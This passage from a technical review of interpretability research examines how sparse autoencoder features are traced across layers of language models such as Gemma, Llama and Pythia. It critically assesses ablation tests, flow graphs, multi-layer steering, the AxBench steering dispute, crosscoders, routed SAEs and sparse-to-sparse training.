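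They also tested the output side by ablation, removing about 50 to 100 token-related latents at each of 16 layers across Gemma 2 9B and Llama. The median change in the score of the latent's top token ranged from 0.8 to 7.1, compared with at most about 0.13 for removing a similarly sized latent that had failed the tests. This comparison somewhat favors the token-related latents, since the other latent was not expected to affect that token. However, removing token-related latents also changed the model's predictions over the whole vocabulary much more. In Gemma, the effect on the top token grew from 0.8 at layer 20 to 7.1 at layer 40. Ablation cannot test the input side, because removing a latent's output does not show what activates it.

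These results suggest one reason matches between distant layers fail. If an early latent represents the current word and a late one represents the next word, the two may belong to the same computation without pointing in similar directions. The results also fit the earlier finding that labels based on input text work less well in late layers.

Many latents in the middle of the network match neither input nor output tokens, and some may guide attention instead. An attention head determines which tokens to take information from by comparing a "query" vector from one token with "key" vectors from that token and earlier ones. Liu and Deng multiplied decoder directions by the next layer's query and key matrices and looked for latents whose queries focus on a few others. Removing such a latent typically changed the next layer's attention pattern at least 43 times as much as removing a comparison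 latent. In the Gemma models, overall scores for this interaction were highest in the middle layers. The analysis covers only the next layer, so it would miss a latent whose output is first used by an attention head several layers later.

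## Tracing features by removing their predecessors

Neither similar decoder directions nor joint firing shows that a later latent depends on an earlier one, so researchers again test the link by ablation. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev and colleagues guess each latent's origin from cosine similarity, then test the guess by removing the supposed predecessor. They also use these links to steer Gemma 2 2B's text towards or away from a theme.

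### Four possible origins

A direction in a layer's output can come from the stream that entered the layer, its attention output or its MLP output. For each latent in a layer's residual-stream dictionary, Laptev and colleagues find the most similar decoder direction in the dictionary for each source. The three cosine similarities suggest an origin:

| Similarity to the previous stream | Similarity to the MLP or attention output | Suggested origin |
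|---|---|---|
| High | Low for both | Carried over from the previous layer |
| High | High for at least one | Processed by that part of the layer |
| Low | High for at least one | Newly formed in this layer |
| Low | Low for both | Unexplained |

The cutoffs between high and low differ by layer. The search runs backwards, from a latent to its predecessors, because a forward search starts from latents that already exist and so is less useful for finding new ones.

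Repeating the search layer by layer gives a flow graph. One graph starts from a layer 24 latent for particle physics and runs back to layer 0. At layer 7, the latent has a similarity of only 0.3 to its match in the previous stream, which concerns dark matter, but 0.82 to an MLP latent for datasets and classification. From layer 7 on, the labels refer more often to measurements. At layer 17, the similarities are 0.48 and 0.79, and the MLP latent concerns gauge theories, which underlie the Standard Model. The researchers interpret both cases as the MLP adding something to an existing feature. Yet in their steering experiments, they cut a graph wherever similarity to the previous stream is below 0.5, as it is at both of these layers.

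The search always returns a nearest neighbour, so a graph can reach layer 0 even if the feature began in a much later layer. For example, the particle physics graph ends at a layer 0 latent whose label is about neglect or care in family relationships, which seems unrelated to particle physics.

Flow graphs may still help explain surprising behaviour. Other researchers had found that strongly amplifying a layer 12 latent for London made Gemma write about fashion and exhibitions. The graph for that latent includes fashion-related latents in earlier layers. These may explain the behaviour, but Laptev and colleagues already knew about it when they looked for an explanation in the graph.

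### Which predecessors fire with a latent

If similar directions indicate a real link, a latent and its predecessor should often be active on the same tokens. Laptev and colleagues checked this on web pages, simple stories, mathematical text and Python code, using 250 samples from each dataset and five random tokens per sample. For every latent active on those 5,000 tokens, they recorded which of its three predecessors were also active. The possible combinations form eight groups, from "all three" to "none".

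The groups differed in their similarity scores. For example, the researchers compared latents that fired with only their MLP predecessor and latents that fired with both their MLP and attention predecessors. The two groups differed significantly in similarity to the attention output in every test. They also differed significantly in similarity to the previous stream in 67% of tests and to the MLP output in 72%, even though the activity of those predecessors was the same in both groups. With enough activations, a significance test detects even tiny differences, so the share of tests passed does not measure how well similarity predicts a latent's origin.

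"None" was the largest group in Gemma, which the researchers suggest may be because some latents fire sporadically or because the matching failed. Groups with an active attention predecessor were rare in Gemma but common in Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope's dictionaries, so the researchers suspected that their own attention SAEs for Gemma were poorly trained. A latent's group also varied with context, so its origin depends partly on the token. A latent that fired with only its attention predecessor on one token had a 45% chance of also appearing in the group where both the attention and stream predecessors were active.

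The mix of origins changed with depth in Gemma 2 2B:

- In layers 0 to 5, the origins were unstable, with many latents that had no active predecessor or only one in the previous stream.
- In layers 6 to 15, the mix was fairly steady.
- In layers 16 to 25, more and more latents had an active predecessor only in the previous stream. Latents with only an MLP predecessor became less common after layer 18.

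Llama showed a similar pattern, with divisions after layers 8 and 16. The researchers conclude that later layers form fewer new features. This fits with SAE Match, which found that late Gemma layers are more similar to each other than earlier ones.

The instability at the start may be concentrated in the first two layers. Cho and colleagues measured the share of latents in Gemma 2 2B that had no counterpart in the next layer with a cosine similarity of at least 0.3. It was 82.8% from layer 0 to layer 1 and 51.9% from layer 1 to layer 2, but below 5% in later layers. A similarity of 0.3 is a loose threshold, so latents that meet it may still have changed considerably.

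### The deactivation test

Laptev and colleagues then removed predecessors from the running model. They took 35 web texts, chose five random tokens in each, and sampled up to 25 active latents per token at layers 6, 12 and 18, for a total of 13,106. They changed the activation vector h only at the chosen token, using

h + (r − 1) · a · d

where a is the predecessor's activation, d is its decoder direction and r sets the strength. Setting r to 0 removes the predecessor, and setting it to 1 changes nothing.

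They measured how often the later latent stopped firing and by what fraction its activation fell. The success rate counts only cases with an active predecessor, so it leaves out the "none" group. They compared four ways of choosing the predecessor:

- the most similar latent;
- all five of the most similar latents;
- a random one of those five;
- the latent assigned by one-to-one matching, as in SAE Match.

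Removing the most similar latent worked much better than removing a random one of the top five. Removing all five rarely did better than removing the most similar one when the predecessor was in the MLP or attention output. The differences appeared mainly when a latent had predecessors in both the previous stream and either the MLP or attention output.

A latent with several active predecessors was harder to switch off. Removing one of them lowered its activation less than removing a sole predecessor did, and switching it off usually required removing all of them. Sometimes the latent kept firing even then, which the researchers take as a sign that their matching missed some causes.

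### How much of the effect is subtraction

As in the ablation check on GPT-2 small, part of the effect is expected even if the layer does nothing with the feature. Let e be the later latent's encoder direction. Removing a predecessor from the previous stream changes the later latent's score by

−a(e · d) + e · (Δatt + Δmlp)

where Δatt and Δmlp are the resulting changes in what the layer's attention and MLP write. The first term is the subtraction itself, which the residual stream carries forward. If a is 10 and e · d is 0.8, this term is −8. A latent with a score of 12 and a threshold of 5 then falls to 4 and switches off, even if attention and the MLP both ignored the feature.

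The matching method tends to pick pairs for which this first term is large, because it selects similar decoder directions and, in Gemma Scope, a latent's encoder and decoder directions are usually alike. A latent chosen at random from the top five has a less similar direction on average, so the subtraction is smaller. The advantage of the most similar latent therefore adds only a little to what the cosine similarities already implied.

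When the predecessor is in the MLP output, the second term is zero. The MLP output is added last before the dictionary reads the stream, so one could calculate the change in score without running the model again. A successful removal shows that the latent depended on the MLP output, but not how the MLP computed that output or from which earlier features.

Addition can also explain why latents with several predecessors are harder to switch off. One remaining contribution may be enough to keep the score above the threshold, as in an OR gate built from addition. Laptev and colleagues interpret this pattern as circuit-like behaviour, but it requires only two contributions in the same direction.

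The test is therefore good evidence for pass-through, since it shows that a direction already in the residual stream was keeping the later latent above its threshold. A researcher could isolate the layer's own computation by subtracting the same vector before the layer in one run and after it in another. Any difference between the results would have to come from attention or the MLP. The researchers did not make this comparison.

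One of their results does suggest computation. When a latent had predecessors in both the previous stream and the MLP or attention output, removing the stream predecessor switched off the other predecessor about as often as it switched off the latent itself. Subtraction alone cannot explain this, because the MLP or attention had to write something different once the feature was missing. Droste and colleagues similarly found that residual-stream latents in Pythia-160M often help activate MLP latents.

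### Self-repair by later layers

Effects further downstream are harder to interpret because later layers can partly compensate for a removal. According to *The Hydra Effect* (2023), removing one attention layer causes another layer to compensate, even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extends the finding to individual attention heads and a broad sample of training text. The compensation was imperfect and noisy, and part of it came from a small set of MLP neurons that normally erase the output of earlier components.

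Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this apparent repair occurs because some units always counteract an earlier signal and stop when it is removed, not because the model has a special response to damage. Suppose a signal adds 10 to the score of the right answer and also causes these units to subtract 4. Removing the signal lowers the score by only 6, as though the model had repaired 4 points of the damage.

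The researchers tested this on four chat models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the total effect on the answer. They moved these neurons' activations in steps from their normal values to the values for the opposite answer, and measured the contributions of later units. Of the 81 units that the signal could reach, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those worked against the signal. The responses were nearly linear. Lines fitted at three signal strengths explained 65% to 91% of the variance in responses at two others, depending on the model. A backup that switched on only after damage would more likely produce a bend or a jump. The evidence covers one task and, in a smaller test, some attention heads in GPT-2 small.

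A small change in the output after a removal does not prove that the feature was unimportant. The deactivation test largely avoids this problem because it measures the effect at the end of the same layer. Steering does not avoid it, because after a theme is removed at layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, 20 more layers can respond. Laptev and colleagues suggest that removing a theme early may let later layers recover general linguistic information, but they did not measure this.

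### Steering several layers at once

Steering means changing a model's activations to influence its text. Laptev and colleagues first tried to suppress scientific concepts in continuations of "I think that the biggest problem of contemporary theoretical physics is". They chose ten physics-related latents from Neuronpedia and used flow graphs to find related latents in other layers. GPT-4o mini rated each text for the theme and for coherence, and the researchers combined the ratings as

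(1 − theme) × coherence

so a text scored well only if it avoided the theme and remained readable.

Changing the latents from the flow graphs suppressed the theme better than changing only the original ten, and the result depended less on the chosen strength. Spreading the change over all layers up to a given point also worked better than changing one layer. The researchers suggest that several small adjustments disturb the model's activations less than one large one. But the original ten latents already spanned seven layers, so the gain over them came from adding related latents rather than from steering at more than one layer. The experiment covered only one theme and one prompt, and it had no control that removed the same number of unrelated latents.

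To promote a theme, the researchers started from layer 12 latents for anger, mental health, weddings and religion, and added the directions of related latents to every token. Steering at several layers usually made the theme stronger but could make the text less coherent, partly because the additions accumulate. If latents in ten successive layers point in the same direction, adding 3 units at each layer leaves about 30 units in the residual stream by the end. The researchers tried reducing the strength with depth, but they did not match the total push across methods.

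For a fifth theme, research methodology, steering worked best at layer 5, although none of the original latents were there. A flow graph can therefore reveal useful places to intervene that a search by label misses. However, the researchers set the steering strengths by hand and warn that better tuning might change the conclusion.

Later work has developed the approach. *CircuitSteer* (2026) describes a method that finds a chain of latents for a behaviour, averages their decoder directions within each layer and adds the averages at several layers. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) compare interventions that shift the model's output probabilities by the same amount. This helps to show whether an intervention works better because its latents are better chosen or because it is stronger.

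### Simple baselines and the AxBench dispute

Laptev and colleagues compared their method only with other ways of steering by SAE latents. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared a wider range of steering methods, though each was applied at one layer at a time. It used 500 concepts from Gemma Scope's labels for each of two layers in the 2B and 9B chat versions of Gemma 2. A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 for its use of the concept, its adherence to the instruction and its fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

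Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894 on average, while steering with SAE latents scored 0.165. Difference in means, another simple method, scored 0.239. It subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and adds the result during generation. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor automatic labels account for at least part of the SAEs' low score. If a latent's label is wrong, steering with it won't produce the labelled concept, even if the latent has a clear effect.

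Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, replied that many of the latents mainly detected input patterns instead of promoting output tokens. To find latents that do promote tokens, they amplified a latent once on a neutral prompt and measured how much the tokens associated with its decoder direction rose in the model's predictions. In Gemma 2, latents in the first half of the network typically scored near zero, and those in the last third scored much higher. Because the test measures a change in output, tied embeddings cannot make an early word detector look like an output latent, as they can when weights are projected onto the vocabulary.

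The table compares scores on the 9B model. LoRA is a lightweight form of finetuning.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE latents, as tested by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, as tested by Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latents, as tested by Arad and colleagues, filtered by effect on output | 0.546 | 0.470 |

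Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement, but part of it was present before filtering. In their set-up, the filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. Filtering out latents also removes the concepts that came from them, so the filtered scores cover fewer concepts than the other methods' scores.

A second reply, *Steering LLMs?* by Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), focused on labels. They matched latents to the tags that users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept the 50 best matches for each site and tuned the steering strength for each latent. On several sites, the selected latents scored close to LoRA's published result but below prompting. Prompting also scored higher on these concepts than on the original ones, so simpler concepts may explain part of the gain. Jørgensen and Hansen did not manage to steer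 Llama 3.1 8B well with Llama Scope.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that choosing latents only by how strongly their activity correlates with a behaviour gives suboptimal results, and suggests adding related latents that feature splitting has separated. In the 9B model tested in *Look Before You Steer* (2026), 2.7% of the selected latents at layer 20 did not respond at any tested strength, compared with 46% at layer 36. This could still be consistent with the finding that late latents affect output more, because the residual stream vector usually grows longer with depth, so a steering change of fixed size may matter less in later layers.

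The replies show that well-chosen latents can steer much better than the original benchmark suggested, but prompting is still clearly better in every comparison on the benchmark. The replies do not test flow graphs.

### Removing single-token latents

A latent that responds to a single token makes a simpler test, because the researcher knows which token should be affected. Cho and colleagues removed such latents one at a time, at every layer, in seven combinations of model and dictionary, and measured the change in the model's score for that token as the next token. For comparison, they removed other latents of similar strength from the same dictionary. Removing the single-token latents did significantly more damage in 178 of 208 layers.

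This measure also includes the direct effect of subtracting a latent's direction. The researchers selected latents whose decoder directions resemble a word's embedding, and because Gemma 2 ties its input and output embeddings, that direction also promotes the word as an output. They therefore compared some of the latents with others whose directions were as close to the word's embedding as they could find. Removing the single-token latents still had a larger effect in eight of nine tests. But exact matches were scarce, and the comparison latents sometimes had large effects too. At layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B, the word's score fell by an average of 1.9 for single-token latents and 1.3 for the comparison group.

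In the Gemma models, removing latents from later layers damaged the output more. With Gemma Scope's dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, the word's score fell by an average of 0.02 for removals in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 for those in the last quarter. Early removals caused 4 to 16 times as much total disruption in the layers between the removed latent and the output as late removals did. Cho and colleagues conclude that early latents support later processing, while late ones shape the output directly. However, the total is higher for early removals partly because more layers come after them.

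In Llama 3.1 8B, the damage was greatest at layer 1, stayed substantial through the middle layers and almost vanished near the end. The increase with depth seen in the Gemma models is therefore not a general rule.

The results also differed between dictionaries. The table's third column gives the number of layers where removing single-token latents significantly changed at least one later layer. The last column gives the share of latents for which the word's rank stayed within twice its original value after removal, when the researchers converted the stream at the same layer into token scores.

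| Model and dictionary | Layers with significant output damage | Layers affecting a later layer | Rank largely unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | 25 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | 41 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | 24 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 68% |
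| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | 10 of 32 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 96% |

A high value in the last column means that the rest of the activation already favoured the word strongly enough. Cho and colleagues call this column "recovery" and interpret high values as a sign that other latents compensate, but no later layer has run at that point, so nothing could have compensated yet.

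They also describe latents in Llama Scope as locally redundant, unlike those in the other two families. But they tested Llama Scope only on Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1, and the other dictionaries only on different models, so the difference could come from the models as easily as from the dictionaries.

Comparisons within one model are more informative. In 627 pairs of latents matched by word and layer, removing the BatchTopK latent disturbed later layers more than removing the Gemma Scope one. The activation rule does not clearly explain this difference, because among dictionaries of equal width at layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B, removing JumpReLU latents lowered the word's rank more than removing TopK latents. With TopK, the average fall in the word's score grew from 0.04 with 100 active latents to 0.15 with 25, while with JumpReLU it stayed near 0.04 at every sparsity level.

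The choice of dictionary matters more for some tokens than for others. Removing a latent affected a similar number of later layers with Gemma Scope and BatchTopK in 93% of pairs for tokens from code and mathematics, but in only 29% for function words. At layer 22, removing the latent for "al", as in "et al.", lowered the token's score by 0.38 with Gemma Scope and by 2.72 with BatchTopK. Cho and colleagues recommend repeating ablation tests whenever a researcher switches to another family of dictionaries, even for the same model.

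## Dictionaries trained on several layers at once

Matching features between separately trained dictionaries cannot fully distinguish changes in the model from differences between the SAEs. Several groups have therefore trained dictionaries on multiple layers at once, so that features are linked across layers during training.

| Design | How training links the layers | When two layers share a feature |
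|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer SAE | All layers use one dictionary | The same latent fires at both |
| Crosscoder | Each latent has one activation but a separate direction for each layer | One latent writes a sizeable vector at both |
| Routed SAE | One dictionary reads a single chosen layer for each token | The same latent fires at one layer on some tokens and at the other on others |
| Sparse-to-sparse learning | Each layer's latents learn to predict the next layer's | A latent's decoder direction strongly raises the score of a latent in the next layer |

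### One dictionary for every layer

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained one TopK SAE on the residual stream vectors from every layer of a model. Each vector counts as a separate training example, so a token in a 12-layer model supplies 12 of them. For token t at layer ℓ, the code and the reconstruction are

h(t, ℓ) = ReLU(TopK(W_enc x(t, ℓ) − b))

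x̂(t, ℓ) = W_dec h(t, ℓ) + b

The matrices and the offset b are the same for every ℓ, so each latent has the same direction at every layer. The researchers standardise each vector first and measure the error relative to the variance, because otherwise the longer vectors of the later layers would dominate training. The method uses fewer parameters than training one SAE per layer on the same text, but about as much computation.

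Lawson and colleagues worked mainly with Pythia models of several sizes. They expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on in the layers after it. To test this, they treated the layer as a random variable. For latent j on token t, the weight of layer ℓ is its share of the latent's total activation:

P(ℓ | t, j) = h_j(t, ℓ) / Σ_m h_j(t, m)

The variance of this distribution is zero if the latent fires at only one layer, and it grows as the firing spreads out. The researchers calculated it for single tokens and for each latent over many tokens.

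The two variances distinguish cases that look alike in an overall count. Suppose one latent is active at constant strength from layer 3 through layer 9 on every token where it fires. Its variance is 4 both on each token and over all tokens. Another latent fires only at layer 3 on half of its tokens and only at layer 9 on the other half, so its variance is 0 on each token but 9 over all tokens. Both latents are active at more than one layer, but only the first tracks a feature through depth.

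The real latents mostly resembled the one whose active layer changes from token to token. Over 10 million tokens, the variance in active layer for one latent was on average 54% to 88% of the variance for all latents, so a typical latent fired at widely separated layers. But the variance on a single token was only about 1% to 10% of that latent's overall variance. For a given token, most latents were active at a single layer.

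That result is surprising, because the residual stream vectors of neighbouring layers are fairly similar, and more so in larger models. One possible cause is the TopK rule, which keeps only the 32 highest-scoring latents active. If a feature stays at constant strength while the stream vector doubles in length, standardising the vector halves the score of the feature's latent. The latent can then drop out of the top 32 even though the feature is still present.

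Another possible cause is that the model's coordinates shift from layer to layer. Lawson and colleagues tested this by applying a tuned lens, a learned linear map from one layer's activations into the last layer's coordinates, to each vector before encoding. The spread on single tokens rose somewhat relative to the spread over many tokens, but the spread over many tokens fell to between 37% and 41% of the total variance. Correcting the coordinates therefore did not clearly make latents persist across more layers.

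The dictionary might also have learned a separate copy of the same feature for each layer. The researchers looked for such copies by comparing the decoder directions with random vectors and with an artificial dictionary made of noisy duplicates. The duplicates had cosine similarities clustered around 0.5. The learned directions were only slightly more alike than random ones, and high similarities were rare. Near-copies are therefore an unlikely explanation, but this test would not detect them if a feature's direction turned by much more than 60 degrees between layers.

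By the variance measure, the overall spread grew with model size, which would fit the idea that each layer of a deep model makes smaller changes. But the number of layers at which a latent fired on at least 10,000 of the 10 million tokens did not grow with model size. As dictionaries became wider, the variance measure rose but this count fell, perhaps because latents in wide dictionaries fire too rarely to reach the cutoff.

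The design worked less well for Gemma 2 2B than for the Pythia models. Replacing one layer's activations with the reconstruction raised the loss by 0.40 to 0.57 on average in the Pythia models, but by 1.48 in Gemma 2 2B, even after two and a half times as much training.

### Reusing a dictionary at a neighbouring layer

A more limited form of sharing is to apply one layer's SAE to the next layer. Lawson and colleagues tried this on Pythia-70M, which has six layers. They left out the last layer, whose activations represent only the next-token prediction. The table gives the fraction of variance unexplained, where lower is better.

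| SAE trained on | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 0.067 | 0.380 | 0.634 | 0.660 | 0.676 |
| Layer 1 | 0.296 | 0.101 | 0.473 | 0.576 | 0.645 |
| Layer 2 | 0.653 | 0.427 | 0.102 | 0.439 | 0.609 |
| Layer 3 | 0.709 | 0.582 | 0.338 | 0.091 | 0.474 |
| Layer 4 | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.570 | 0.404 | 0.136 |
| All layers | 0.069 | 0.112 | 0.121 | 0.104 | 0.137 |

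An SAE loses much of its accuracy when applied one layer away from the layer it was trained on. The unexplained share rises from at most 14% to between 30% and 47%, and the increase in the model's loss rises from at most 0.54 to between 0.87 and 2.3. The model has only six layers and each does a large part of the computation, so an SAE may transfer better between neighbouring layers in a deeper model.

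In all four pairs of neighbouring layers, the later layer's SAE did better on the earlier layer than the earlier layer's SAE did on the later one. This is expected if most features stay in the residual stream, because the later SAE would have been trained on both the old features and the new ones, while the earlier SAE was trained only on the old ones.

The SAE trained on all layers performs nearly as well as the specialised SAEs, although it is no wider than any one of them. One dictionary can therefore serve several layers if it is trained on all of them. A compromise is to train one SAE for each group of neighbouring layers. Each latent then keeps the same index throughout a group, but researchers still have to match latents between groups. A change in features at the boundary between two groups may also come from the switch of dictionary.

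The choice of which layers to group together can matter. In Pythia-410M, Lawson and colleagues found that the performance of single-layer SAEs changed sharply between layers 4 and 5. An SAE trained on a group that included both layers would have to represent two rather different kinds of activation.

### Crosscoders

The multi-layer SAE gives every token a separate code at each layer. Lawson and colleagues first tried joining all the layers' activations into one vector with a single code, but abandoned this because a single code cannot show how a latent's activation changes from layer to layer.

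A crosscoder does use a single code, but it recovers the information about depth from the decoder. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the design in a preliminary research note. Its encoder adds up evidence from every layer, and its decoder rebuilds each layer with a separate matrix:

f = σ(Σ_ℓ W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ) + b_enc)

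x̂(ℓ) = W_dec(ℓ) f + b_dec(ℓ)

The loss adds up the errors of all layers and penalises each latent by its activation times the total length of its decoder vectors:

loss = Σ_ℓ ‖x(ℓ) − x̂(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ_i f_i Σ_ℓ ‖d_i(ℓ)‖

Here d_i(ℓ) is the decoder vector of latent i at layer ℓ. Its length shows how strongly the feature is present at that layer. Suppose a latent has decoder vectors of length 0.1, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.3 at four successive layers. When it has an activation of 5, it adds vectors of length 0.5, 4, 5 and 1.5. The feature is almost absent at the first layer, peaks at the third and fades at the fourth. Lindsey and colleagues found that most latents peak at a particular layer and weaken on either side, sometimes abruptly but often gradually.

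The directions of a latent's decoder vectors add information that their lengths don't. If the vectors at two layers point the same way, the residual stream may simply have carried the feature forward. If they point in different directions, the model may have rewritten the feature, or the latent may have combined two features that tend to occur together.

A crosscoder latent's profile over the layers has the same shape for every token, because only its overall activation can change. This is a strong assumption, since a feature for France could be present from the first layer on the word "France" but reach a later pronoun only after attention has moved the information there. Lawson and colleagues' results suggest that such variation is common. A crosscoder would have to use a separate latent for each profile or average the two, and a researcher might mistake the average for gradual growth on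 every token.

The encoder causes another problem for tracing because it reads all layers at once. A latent's activation can depend on something the model computes only in layer 20, while its decoder helps to rebuild layer 2. The latent can then appear to be present before the model has computed the information it depends on.

### Crosscoders that read only one layer

Gemma Scope 2 avoids this with "weakly causal" crosscoders. Each latent reads a single layer and writes to that layer and later ones:

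f(ℓ) = σ(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ) + b_enc(ℓ))

x̂(m) = Σ_{ℓ≤m} W_dec(ℓ→m) f(ℓ) + b_dec(m)

Each latent therefore starts at a specific layer, and information from later layers cannot affect it. Cross-layer transcoders have the same constraint but predict MLP outputs.

This design needs a decoder matrix for every pair of a reading layer and a writing layer, which means 10 matrices for four layers and 351 for 26. McDougall and colleagues therefore trained these crosscoders on only four layers of each model, so the crosscoders show only roughly where a feature first appears. In the 4B model, the first two layers are 9 and 17, so a feature whose latent starts at layer 17 could have arisen anywhere from layer 10 to layer 17.

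To save computation, the researchers built each crosscoder from SAEs they had already trained on single layers. They first tried combining the earliest latents of each Matryoshka dictionary, which tend to be the most general. This selected many duplicates, because different layers supplied latents for roughly the same concept.

The method goes through the layers in order. Whenever it selects a latent, it finds the most similar latent in each later SAE and excludes it from selection. Similarity is the dot product between the earlier latent's decoder direction and the later latent's encoder direction, which measures how strongly the earlier latent's output would activate the later one. Training starts with a high target for the number of active latents and lowers it over 50,000 steps.

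This procedure assumes much of what a tracing study is meant to find out. For each early latent, it excludes the nearest later latent. McDougall and colleagues mention no minimum similarity, so when an early latent has no real successor, the procedure may still exclude an unrelated one. Training can relearn a latent excluded by mistake, but the starting point favours one latent for each persistent feature.

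During training, the decoder directions moved away from their starting points, but their average cosine similarity to them remained "fairly high". McDougall and colleagues conclude that single-layer latents are good approximations of what a multi-layer model needs. If so, that is encouraging for studies based on separate SAEs. But training that starts from a good solution often stays near it. Training a crosscoder from random directions would be a stronger test, because it could show whether the model learns similar latents without that starting point.

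### Choosing one layer for each token

RouteSAE also uses one dictionary for several layers, but encodes only one layer per token. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, add up the token's activations from all candidate layers and use a small learned matrix, the router, to turn the sum into a probability for each layer:

p = softmax(W_router Σ_ℓ x(ℓ))

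The SAE then receives the activation from the most probable layer, multiplied by that layer's probability. Because it never encodes the same token at two layers, it cannot trace a feature through a single forward pass and shows only at which layers a latent fires on different tokens.

Shi and colleagues tested RouteSAE on layers 3 to 11 of Llama 3.2 1B, a chat model with 16 layers, and compared it with SAEs trained on layer 11 alone. With 64 active latents, RouteSAE found 22.5% more interpretable features and scored 22.3% higher when GPT-4o rated a sample of them. A control with random routing weights sometimes found more features than RouteSAE, and its ratings were second only to RouteSAE's. Much of the gain may therefore come from training on a mixture of layers rather than from choosing the right one.

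The router may not vary its choice of layer much. Shi and colleagues report that routing weights are highest for the shallow and deep layers and lower in between. But when Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained RouteSAE on the same model and layers in *ScopeSAE*, the router selected layer 3 for 99.4% of tokens. RouteSAE also produced 2,784 interpretable features, slightly fewer than the 2,916 from an ordinary TopK SAE at layer 11.

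Zeng and colleagues attribute the collapse to the training objective, which rewards the router for picking whichever layer is easiest to reconstruct. The two findings could both be true if the published weights are averages of the probabilities. With nine layers, a router could give layer 3 a probability of 0.13 on every token and divide the rest evenly among the others. It would always select layer 3, but the average weights would look balanced. The loss encourages such near-ties because it measures the error after multiplying the activation by its probability. Halving the probability therefore cuts the squared error to a quarter without improving the SAE.

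ScopeSAE, proposed by Zeng and colleagues, chooses the layer for each token by its influence on the prediction. It scores each layer by multiplying the layer's activation elementwise by the gradient of the next token's log-probability with respect to that activation, then summing the products. The score estimates how much the log-probability would fall if the activation were zero. ScopeSAE trains the SAE on the activation from the layer with the highest score.

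Each layer from 3 to 11 was selected for between 8% and 18% of tokens, and the SAE found 5,319 interpretable features. Of 100 sampled latents, 87 had all of their strongest activations in a single layer. This is consistent with the wide spread that Lawson and colleagues found over many tokens, because their measure covers every layer and includes weak activations.

When Zeng and colleagues put the reconstruction back into the model, the loss fell by 0.20 instead of rising. It fell on tokens the model already predicted correctly and rose on the others, so the SAE seems to sharpen existing predictions. The model's output probabilities also moved further from the original than with a TopK SAE. These changes are a disadvantage for tracing, which aims to describe the model's original computation.

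### Training one layer's code to predict the next

Sparse-to-sparse learning keeps a separate dictionary for each layer and trains the connection between them. In the method of Kaneko and colleagues, each layer's latents first learn to predict the activation vector that enters the next layer:

z(t) = TopK(W_enc(t) h(t) + b_enc(t))

ĥ(t+1) = W_dec(t) z(t) + b_dec(t)

Here t is the layer, h(t) is the stream entering it and z(t) is the code. In a second phase, the target changes from the next layer's activation to its code. The method passes the predicted activation through the next layer's encoder and compares the result ẑ(t+1) with the code of the real activation:

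loss = ‖ẑ(t+1) − z(t+1)‖²

This phase starts at the last layer, where the latents learn to reproduce the model's output probabilities, and works backwards. The number of active latents falls from 64 to 32. Training from the first layer to the last gave weaker steering, which supports the idea that the output should guide what earlier layers learn.

To find a latent's successor in the next layer, the researchers calculate W_enc(t+1) W_dec(t). Each entry is the dot product of one latent's decoder direction with a next-layer latent's encoder direction, so it estimates how much the earlier latent raises the later one's score. In GPT-2 Large, the five strongest links made up 55% of a latent's total link strength with sparse-to-sparse learning, compared with 37% for crosscoders and 23% for ordinary SAEs. Sparse-to-sparse learning had the most concentrated links by this measure in all eight models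 tested, which ranged from 124 million to about 2 billion parameters.

These scores are weak evidence by themselves, because the training objective rewards predictable links. For example, in one control, a freely learned matrix mapped one code directly to the next. Its five strongest links made up 77% of the total, more than with the full method. But the scores of one layer's latents predicted only 31% of the variance in the next layer's, slightly less than when the stream's activation was passed on unchanged (32%). The full method reached 59%, so it learned more than that the stream changes slowly, although slow change accounts for a good part of the score.

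Ablation gives better evidence because the second phase does not directly train for it. Kaneko and colleagues removed the one, two, four or eight most active latents at a layer and measured how far the model's output probabilities moved. The average shift was 0.216, compared with 0.185 for the strongest alternative, SAEs trained on the model's output, although that alternative had the larger effect on Pythia-160M. In GPT-2 Large, removing the most active latents had 1.52 times the effect of removing other active latents of matched strength, compared with 1.37 times for the output-trained SAEs.

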